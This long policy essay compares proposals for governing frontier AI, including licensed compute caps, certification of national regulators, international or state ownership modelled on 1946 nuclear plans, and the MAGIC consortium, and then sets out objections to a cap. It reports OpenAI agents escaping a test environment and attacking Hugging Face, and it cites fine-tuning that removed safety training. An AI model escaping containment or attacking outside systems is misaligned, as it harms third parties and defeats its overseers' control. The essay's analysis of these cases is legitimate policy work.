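O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes joint regulation of AI supply chains, starting with the United States and its democratic allies. He also discussed this regulation on a Lawfare podcast, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024). His model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about sharing the benefits and reducing the dangers. Allies are more willing to share technical information, and a smaller group can agree sooner. Trager and colleagues note, however, that outsiders may see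 the standards of any such club as illegitimate and ignore them.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which Just Security published on 18 November, they argue that states can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right about both, the two governments need audits more than threats, because each would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would mainly want evidence that the other was also holding back.

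### One firm, from application to suspension

If the company with 50,000 H100s wanted to train a successor with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute used for its existing model, the run would last about 70 days at the speed assumed earlier. The MIRI draft would forbid this run, but under a certified regime without a cap at that level, the company could apply for a licence.

The IAIO has to decide whether the company's state qualifies for a certificate before the company does anything. If the state doesn't have one, the company might be unable to import more chips or sell its model in certified countries, however careful it is.

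The national regulator makes the next decisions, and no foreign official needs to see the code. The regulator licenses the data centre, which is 50 times over the example threshold, and then the company. The company submits its plans and a risk assessment for the run. In Belfield's stricter version, the company must also argue that the run is acceptably safe, and the regulator can refuse.

During the 70 days, the regulator checks that the declared run uses the declared hardware. It can also require tests of the partly trained model. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the national regulator decides what to do if a test shows a dangerous ability. Under the conditional treaty, the network of institutes could pause the run even if the national regulator wanted it to continue.

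After training, the company asks to release the model. The regulator can agree, ask for more tests, or tell the company to add safeguards or train the model further. Suppose it agrees, and a month later outside researchers find a way round the safeguards that lets people use the model to break into banks. The regulator suspends the licence. The company must stop offering the model, and licensed data centres may not supply computing power for it.

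Suspension of this kind has already happened, but without an agreed standard. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June saying it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company shut both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

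Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proportionate emergency powers, and a path towards allies recognising each other's reviews. Such an agency would give firms a procedure to follow, and an international standard would define what they had to prove.

If the regulator refuses to suspend the licence, the IAIO cannot suspend it. It can find that the state no longer enforces the standard and withdraw the certificate, which would harm every AI company in the country. That is a severe penalty for one bad decision, so the IAIO would probably use it only after repeated failures, but banks abroad would need protection much sooner.

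### States that license laxly to win business

A government could offer AI companies quick approval with little scrutiny in return for investment and tax revenue. Other governments might then weaken their own rules to keep their companies from leaving. Trager and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and regard certification as the remedy. When a lax state loses its certificate, companies that moved there lose their customers in certified markets. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* extends this penalty to states that have strict laws but fail to enforce them. Export-control groups have a "no undercut" rule, under which members share information so that a buyer refused by one cannot simply go to another.

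These replies are convincing for a small country that hopes to host companies selling to the rest of the world, because its own market is too small to make up for losing foreign customers. They are less convincing for the countries where most frontier developers are based. To punish the United States, other governments would have to give up American AI and anything made with it. Trager and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the most advanced AI states places on the IAIO's board, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because powerful countries may otherwise stay out. The states with the most to lose from a strict audit would then help to run the organisation that carries it out. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key state left, the duty to enforce the trade restrictions could become only a request, and the agreement might not survive.

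Today, an auditor checking whether the two leading powers could enforce a standard would have reason to fail the United States on money and staff, and to question China's coordination. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, wrote in October 2026 that the main US testing body had an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers had released 59 notable models the previous year, and British developers one. No US federal law specifically required companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China had extensive rules, but it spread supervision over several agencies and had no single specialised body.

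Annual audits could also be too slow, because a state could approve and complete five runs of 70 days between one audit and the next. Trager and colleagues suggest that some states could assess others, as the Federal Aviation Administration does. They also consider making trade conditional on firm-level monitoring by the IAIO or a leading state, but admit that this would be controversial and could make the certificate less valuable. It would also bring back the foreign inspectors whom certification was supposed to keep out.

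PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states to open their markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. This could put some pressure on the United States. Even if it never joined, a company might meet the standard to keep its foreign customers.

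### States that make their own chips

A threat to withhold chips works on countries that have to import them. Belfield responds to doubts about this leverage by arguing that the supply chain is unusually concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps. A country with its own chip factories may therefore still depend on foreign equipment. That would give the other members some influence over China, for example, but very little over the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

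The threat also gives a government a reason to build the missing parts of the supply chain itself. If it succeeds, the others lose their influence, and the new chips may never enter the international registry. A firm promise of chips for certified states would reduce this incentive. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could pass the audit and still be refused chips, since the American restrictions of November 2026 apply to Chinese companies regardless of how well Beijing supervises them.

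Trade in models is another source of pressure, but an uneven one. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. An American ban would hurt both Chinese developers and the American companies that rely on their models. A Chinese import ban would do little further harm to American companies, because China has not approved any American models and those companies officially do not serve Chinese users.

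Supporters of export controls see them as a bargaining tool. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that tighter controls and better enforcement against smuggling would give the United States more leverage if it ever sought an AI treaty with China. Under a certified regime, the United States could use that leverage only if it were ready to relax the controls once China met the standard, and to accept an audit of its own regulator. Wiblin notes that President Trump can veto any AI law Congress passes, and that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

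## International or state ownership of the most dangerous assets

Certification leaves the chips and models with companies that could earn more by exceeding the limit. A third group of proposals would take away their means of doing so by having a public body own the most dangerous assets. Private firms could do the remaining work under licence.

One argument for international or state ownership is that it would make violations easier to detect. At a large private data centre, an inspector may have only hours to work out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. If private firms could not own such data centres, finding a privately owned one would be enough to prove a violation. A public owner would also have no shareholders asking for a better product, so it could hold off building a dangerous system for years.

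An article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks points out that AI executives have no democratic mandate. The American president can order a nuclear launch but answers to voters, and Congress can impeach him, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. The article uses this to argue for regulation, but it is also a reason to have public institutions decide whether to build the most dangerous AI systems.

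### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

American officials first worked out this position for atomic energy. In January 1946, the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. Its board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, reported in March. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the idea of a treaty under which nations would run their own reactors and let inspectors check that nobody was making bombs.

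A reactor built for power can also produce plutonium. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that no inspection system could give reasonable security against a state that wanted to divert the plutonium to weapons, and that a ban resting on good faith and inspection would encourage secret evasion. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, operate the mines, and own the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives.

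*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that under this system "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Finding a uranium mine that the Authority did not run would have been enough to establish a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. The report called such a mine a "red light".

Their second reason was that an agency limited to policing other people's work would soon fail to recognise new dangers, and good scientists would not want to work there. The Authority would learn by running plants itself. It could also choose designs that were easy to audit, and leave a uranium deposit alone if nobody could track its output.

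The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything, because a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would lose public support. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. It classed medical radioactive tracers and small research reactors as safe. Larger power reactors were safe enough, with some supervision, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, treated to make it difficult to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

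Private firms and national bodies could build and run the safe reactors under licence. The Authority would keep ownership of the fuel and lease it to them, probably through their governments to avoid dealing with companies directly. But safe reactors needed fuel from dangerous ones, which also generated power. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

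*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that one of the hardest problems in writing a charter would be providing a way to reclassify activities when new knowledge shifted the boundary between safe and dangerous work. For AI, that boundary would move much faster. As better methods lower the computation needed for a given ability, some work that private firms are allowed to do this year will belong in the public tier next year. A regulator can lower the allowance under a licence, but under public ownership it may have to take over a working business and compensate the owner.

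### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal based on this work to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) was slightly more flexible about ownership. It would give the international authority "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities, and the power to "control, inspect, and license" the others. The authority would manage the plants that made fissile material in dangerous quantities and own what they produced, while its control over mines would vary with local conditions. Otherwise, Baruch promised to interfere as little as possible with existing private and corporate arrangements.

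He also dealt with the risk that a country would seize an international plant on its territory. He thought such a country might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plan therefore spread plants and stockpiles around the world. It made seizure a punishable offence and allowed no great power to veto the punishment.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, according to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the University of Maryland's introduction to Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

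Baruch's plan failed, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) judged that his fears about the spread of nuclear weapons had proved all too accurate. No state handed over a plant, so nobody knows whether international ownership would have worked. But the failure shows how hard it is to agree on a common owner when one side is ahead. Under a similar plan for AI today, the United States would again have to decide when to give up its lead, and its rivals would have to trust it to do so.

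### From public to private ownership in American law

The US Congress applied a similar division at home in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed that August. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission and made it "the exclusive owner of all facilities for the production of fissionable material". The only exceptions were research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also took title to the material and had to compensate anyone who already owned some. It could let a laboratory or hospital keep or receive small amounts, but under the act "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material".

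Private companies could still operate the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. They could also own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was mined.

The next law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, allowed private companies to run reactors commercially under licence, but the US Congress still found it essential that "title to all special nuclear material be in the United States". Special nuclear material meant mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Reactor licences carried the same condition for both the material a reactor used and the material it produced, according to notes to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. A power company could therefore own its reactor while the government owned the fuel and any plutonium that came out.

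Ten years later, the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (US Congress, 1964) ended the government's automatic ownership of these materials. Companies could own them, but only with a licence. The government kept control of the material "whether owned by the Government or others", and could still requisition it in return for compensation. After 1970, the Commission could normally supply fuel to power reactors only by selling it, and the reactors' existing leases had to end by mid-1973.

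President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the old rule against private ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and added that the government would keep the control it needed.

### What public title achieved

Once companies owned the fuel, the US government relied on licences and inspection to keep it out of the wrong hands. This suggests that government ownership had not been essential. Ownership did let the Commission recall fuel from a careless user without buying it back, but it did not help anyone discover that fuel was missing.

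European law combines public ownership of nuclear material with private use. Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty of 1957 makes special fissile materials "the property of the Community". Article 87 gives whoever lawfully possesses them "the unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards and other duties under the treaty. A power company can buy fuel, burn it and keep the profit. The Community's ownership matters little in daily business, and its inspectors check compliance with the safeguards.

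The change in who owned the fuel did not end exclusive operation of the production plants. The 1964 act provided for the Commission to enrich companies' uranium in plants that the Commission owned, so a private enrichment plant would still have been conspicuous. This comes close to the red light that Barnard and colleagues wanted.

American experience is also limited as evidence, because Washington could prosecute a company that broke its licence, whereas an international authority cannot arrest a government. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was mainly concerned with rivalry between nations, and considered the outlook hopeless if nations or their citizens carried on dangerous activities themselves, even under inspection. The world has nevertheless relied on that arrangement for decades, with the IAEA inspecting plants owned by states and companies. It has worked better than the report feared,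 since most countries with civilian reactors have not built bombs. But North Korea expelled the inspectors and made bombs with plutonium from its own reactor, which is the kind of case the report had in mind.

Large training clusters are roughly analogous to enrichment plants, and model weights to nuclear fuel. The history of nuclear control gives some support to putting the clusters under a single public operator, but much less to giving the public legal title to weights that companies still hold. Copying weights is also easier than making plutonium.

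### One facility for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an AI institution that resembles the Atomic Development Authority. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI has described as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or did not comply.

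MAGIC's proponents argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They think someone must watch every large run and be able to stop it, and that this requires a central facility. MAGIC would begin with models of about GPT-4's ability and look for designs that are easier to understand and control. It would build more capable models only if it could prove the existing ones safe. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

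The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements and could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving. Member states would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments.

Private firms could keep their data centres and continue developing specialised AI for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection. They could also train general models below the threshold, but no model above it. One version of the plan adds a lower threshold, above which national regulators would audit training runs. A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), combines MAGIC with a global compute cap and also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

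Hausenloy and colleagues believe enforcing MAGIC would need no new monitoring system within each country, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs. But MAGIC lacks the main advantage of the 1946 plan, which would have made a private enrichment plant illegal in itself. A private cluster of 50,000 chips would be legal under MAGIC, and only some of its uses would be forbidden. Somebody would still have to check how the cluster is being used, so MAGIC would depend on inspection almost as much as a licensed cap does.

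To restore the "red light", so that any large cluster in private hands would itself be a warning sign, states would have to take over every large cluster, including those that serve ordinary customers. Most of the AI industry would then have to rent its computing power from them. States could instead let firms keep chips whose slow connections make them poorly suited to training, much as the 1946 consultants would have let firms use denatured nuclear fuel. Relying on this alone would be unwise. Baruch thought the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, and new training methods might work despite slow connections.

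### Joint projects between states

Under other proposals, governments would build advanced AI together without claiming a worldwide monopoly. Many people call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. As particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, European governments pooled their money. Belfield expected AI to follow a similar path. He wrote in 2024 that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million and could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade.

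CERN took nothing from private owners, and no law prevents anyone else from building an accelerator. It has few competitors because accelerators are expensive and do not earn money. Belfield thought the largest technology companies could probably afford even a training cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, though each would be risking its survival. So unless states also adopted a cap, a CERN for AI would not limit what firms could do, and they could still own and sell everything they do now, in competition with the public laboratory.

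Intelsat, another of Belfield's examples, was more commercial. Governments founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, and members contributed to the cost in proportion to their use. The United States took part through Comsat, a private company with shareholders. An AI organisation structured this way could own the training clusters and weights, while private firms held shares in it and sold services based on its models. Their profits would depend on the joint project. But shareholders in a public monopoly may press it to grow, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

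Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries receive contracts and access to technology according to how much they pay. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

He considers the partnership alongside two alternatives, a private project and a national one, and ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

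| Property | Private companies | One government | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate. He ranks the allied project first on five properties, partly because several democratic governments would watch one another. His rankings for peace and racing are the most doubtful. He excludes China because he thinks a joint project with it is neither feasible nor desirable. Beijing might find a combined Western project at least as threatening as an American one.

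Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI could be partners in the project, and would earn money as contractors if it followed the F-35 model. Belfield would start with a pilot and eventually merge the remaining frontier projects into the partnership, so companies could not expect to keep their own frontier programmes indefinitely. Because the partnership covers only the largest training runs, firms could presumably still own smaller models and sell services based on them.

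### National ownership

A single government could take over frontier development without a treaty, and it could impose stricter security than a company can. Private firms could still have a role, as they did under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The state would own the largest training clusters and the weights of the most capable models, contractors would run the sites, and other firms could use limited versions of the models under licence.

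In American politics, however, calls for a national project have usually aimed to speed up AI development. According to War on the Rocks, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to race to advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the existing race "Manhattan Project 2". Such a programme would use public money to exceed any limit a treaty might set.

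Public ownership would support a capability limit only if the government accepted the limit for itself. A government can revoke the licence of a company that exceeds it, but would have to enforce the rules against itself if it owned the most advanced AI. Belfield ranks a national project last on three properties because rival states may see it as a threat and the government could use it to undermine democracy at home.

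### Whether one owner is safer than many

A single project would end much of the commercial race and leave fewer sites to protect. But it would also put the most capable systems in one place, where a thief, a hostile government or a badly designed model could do more damage than at any one of several competing firms.

Baruch's remedy was to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. This makes sense for uranium, since each host gets only a share. If an AI consortium copies its best model to five countries, each host has the whole model. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but they acknowledge this would make security and control harder. Chips are easier to divide. Belfield describes a design in which the chips for a large training run start working only when every party has cryptographically approved the run, which would give each member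 a veto. The veto could stop a member from training a model alone, but not from stealing an existing model.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets, because the US military hid the project's nature even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project, so it is a poor precedent for keeping a rival power out. MAGIC's safety research could also be dangerous if it leaked. Its researchers might learn to get today's abilities from much smaller models, which would be good for safety inside the facility, but outsiders could apply the same methods to the largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting results before sharing them, even with member states, which would make it hard for those states to know what they were paying for.

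A single owner might also be a poor judge of its own work. Barnard and colleagues wanted the same organisation to develop atomic energy and control it, since developers make knowledgeable inspectors. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both domestically until 1974, when Congress split it up after critics complained that it could not promote nuclear power and regulate it at the same time. MAGIC would need independent inspectors with the power to stop it and enough technical knowledge to disagree with the only people allowed to do the work.

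### The exempt consortium

Another objection to letting any consortium exceed the limit is that nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable AI system, even when governments own the computers. This is why supporters of a cap want one. MAGIC should not train above the threshold if doing so could end in disaster, and if it is safe, other states will ask why they may not do it too. Countries may also accept a rule without exceptions more readily than one that exempts an official project.

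The consortium's exemption would matter from the start. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a consortium that began with models of that size would use 20 times the computation allowed to everyone else. Miotti helped write the MAGIC proposal, but his compute-cap treaty, published a month later, has no such exemption and mentions the MAGIC paper only in its references.

Hausenloy and colleagues can answer that MAGIC would have no competitors, so it could stop whenever it lacked proof of safety. That is a real advantage over a company, but their plan also depends on containing the systems while researchers look for that proof. According to War on the Rocks, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. The incident shows that developers can be wrong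 about what their systems can reach, though it doesn't show that MAGIC's stricter isolation would fail.

A treaty could instead create a public laboratory bound by the same cap as everyone else. The laboratory could study existing models, train inspectors and develop safer designs below the cap. If its researchers later had a good reason to exceed the cap, they could ask for an exception for one supervised run, of the kind the MIRI draft allows.

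## The case against a licensed cap

Many people reject all of these plans. Some want no limit on how capable AI may become. Some worry more about governments deciding who may train AI than about the technology itself. Others want developers to slow down, but would rely on promises from companies rather than a licensing treaty.

### The benefits a cap would delay

If better AI could help cure diseases, people will die of those diseases while a cap holds AI back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes this harm seriously even though he wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

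Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up some beneficial abilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that governments do not accept anything like a 10 percent chance of human extinction from other technologies. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task, but most did not put it that high.

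Whether a cap saves lives on balance depends on how much it lowers the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If unrestricted AI would save a third of them and a cap delays this by ten years, the cap leads to roughly 200 million deaths, or 2.5 percent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the cap saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 percent should therefore reject the cap, while someone who puts it at 10 percent and expects the delay to remove a third of that should accept it.

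The MIRI draft also allows specialised medical AI, which could save some of those lives anyway. That part of the reply holds whatever one thinks of the risk, but the appeal to a 10 percent chance of extinction will persuade only people who already find the estimate plausible.

### Rivals who would not comply

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that regulation would give China the lead in AI. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said in August 2026 of a proposal for a federal body that would test and approve models before release, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A cap would hold American companies back much more than a test would.

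President Trump refused to slow AI in September 2026, shortly after Amodei published his essay. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

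Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their treaty answers the objection about rivals in principle, because it would bind China and everyone else too. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties.

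In June, Miotti went further in the online magazine Persuasion, arguing that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. But a government that expects to control such a system does have an interest in building it first, and Trump's remark suggests that he sees AI this way. Miotti therefore assumes that nobody could keep control, which the other side disputes.

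None of this makes a treaty likely soon. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the MIRI plan cannot start without the United States.

### Licences that protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to supervise it. The economist George Stigler, who set out the theory in 1971, argued that companies often want regulation because a government can forbid competitors from entering the market, which companies cannot do themselves. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

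Sacks thinks Anthropic wants something similar. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker recounts. He has since called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulation aimed at laboratories with many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out.

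These critics don't need to show that Anthropic's warnings are insincere, because a company can honestly fear its own technology and still profit from a rule that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

How much a licence favours large firms depends on where the threshold lies. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the speed used earlier costs about $170 million. An application that costs $1 million to prepare would add less than 1 percent to that. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft begins to require approval, costs less than $6,000, and no university department would spend $1 million on permission for it. Start-ups would be affected from the beginning under a low threshold, but only once they were nearly ready to challenge the leaders under a high one.

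The history of airline regulation also suggests a remedy. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue against new entrants. Congress began to abolish this power in 1978, and many new airlines entered the market. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft as safe. Incumbents would have much less to gain from capturing an AI regulator that considered only safety and licensed everyone who met the standard. They could still press for standards that suit them, since they know most about the technology.

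The remedy does not work if the number of permissions is fixed. If the MIRI draft's limit on chip production took effect, for example, giving chips to one firm might leave fewer for another, and the authorities would have to decide who gets them.

### Developers who publish their weights

Open-weight developers may be unable to get a licence, however careful they are. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* explains that the US administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company used classifiers, which detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them. Anyone who downloads a model can train such guardrails out of it. A regulator that requires safeguards users can't remove will therefore refuse to license an open model, even when it would license the same model offered only through its developer's own service.

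*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights would hurt countries with little computing power. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of those offer the graphics processors used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of these processors, and China has about 15 percent. Other countries can rarely train a large model, but they can download one with open weights, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and laws. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to foreign providers.

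Gomes also argues that restrictions move risk out of sight, because people who lose legal access turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised copies or providers in other countries. He points to a network that American prosecutors dismantled, which had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

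This evidence shows that people evade restrictions. To show that restrictions also make the world less safe, Gomes would need to compare the activity a rule displaces with the activity it prevents. The survey is especially weak support, because an employee who uses a public chatbot against company policy has not evaded a national licensing rule.

His argument about fine-tuning, a light form of post-training, is stronger. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to an open model and to a closed one, which they fine-tuned through the developer's own service. No computation threshold would catch such a small change. A company that keeps its weights private can at least monitor its customers and close their accounts, but fine-tuning can still break the model's safety training.

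Gomes supports some controls, including chips that can report on the work they are doing and an international body comparable to the IAEA. He could accept a licence for large data centres but not one that keeps most countries from obtaining models. The MIRI draft would leave existing open models available, but a Brazilian laboratory would need the consent of both the United States and China to train a modest new one. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging other states to join by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That would give those countries computing power, but not the independence that Gomes wants for them.

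### Who may compute

A government with the authority to stop a dangerous training run could also use it to stop a political opponent's training run. Leicht compares governments' interest in controlling AI to early nation states' interest in disarming warlords and aristocrats. He expects the United States to tighten its control one crisis at a time, until cloud companies need permission to host a model, developers to release one, and multinationals to export weights. Officials' decisions would be hard to predict.

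Leicht thinks government control of AI could last because AI would help maintain it. A state with the best models can use them to monitor chips and watch for competitors, whereas sixteenth-century rulers could not use a printing press to stop others from printing. He also worries about intelligence agencies, because once the list of restricted models is secret, outsiders cannot easily challenge what is on it.

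However, Leicht's account is not really an argument against licensing laws. In the early stage he describes, officials have no legal authority over releases, and companies obey because they fear something worse. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and outside evaluators to know more than the intelligence agencies do. A licence with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would fit those aims, and would protect companies better than informal calls from the White House. A government could still repurpose the monitoring that an international cap requires.

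In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. But they consider the alternative worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

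This argument is consistent with the same group's doubt that anyone can make a superintelligence obey, because it covers both cases. If the system obeys, its owners gain enormous power, and if it doesn't, everyone is in danger. For readers who think superintelligence is close, the comparison is a good reason to prefer the treaty.

The danger of superintelligence does not justify the treaty to people who think superintelligence is far off or impossible, because they would be accepting decades of monitoring to prevent something they don't expect to happen. Scher and colleagues compare the treaty only with an unrestrained race. A critic could prefer strict liability, competition law and public testing, which would spread power more widely than either. The treaty's safeguards are weakest in countries without independent courts, where people most need them. The draft requires every member to monitor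 researchers, and in those countries nobody could make the government stay within the narrow powers it was given.

### Voluntary pacing

Amodei proposed in September that developers slow down without stopping. In 2023 he had not seen the point of a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

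Amodei set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted governments to require the evaluators, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should work together voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time.

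Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside an OpenAI test.

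Anthropic has since postponed the training of its next model on its own, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It also bars any new frontier model from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone can lose much of its lead.

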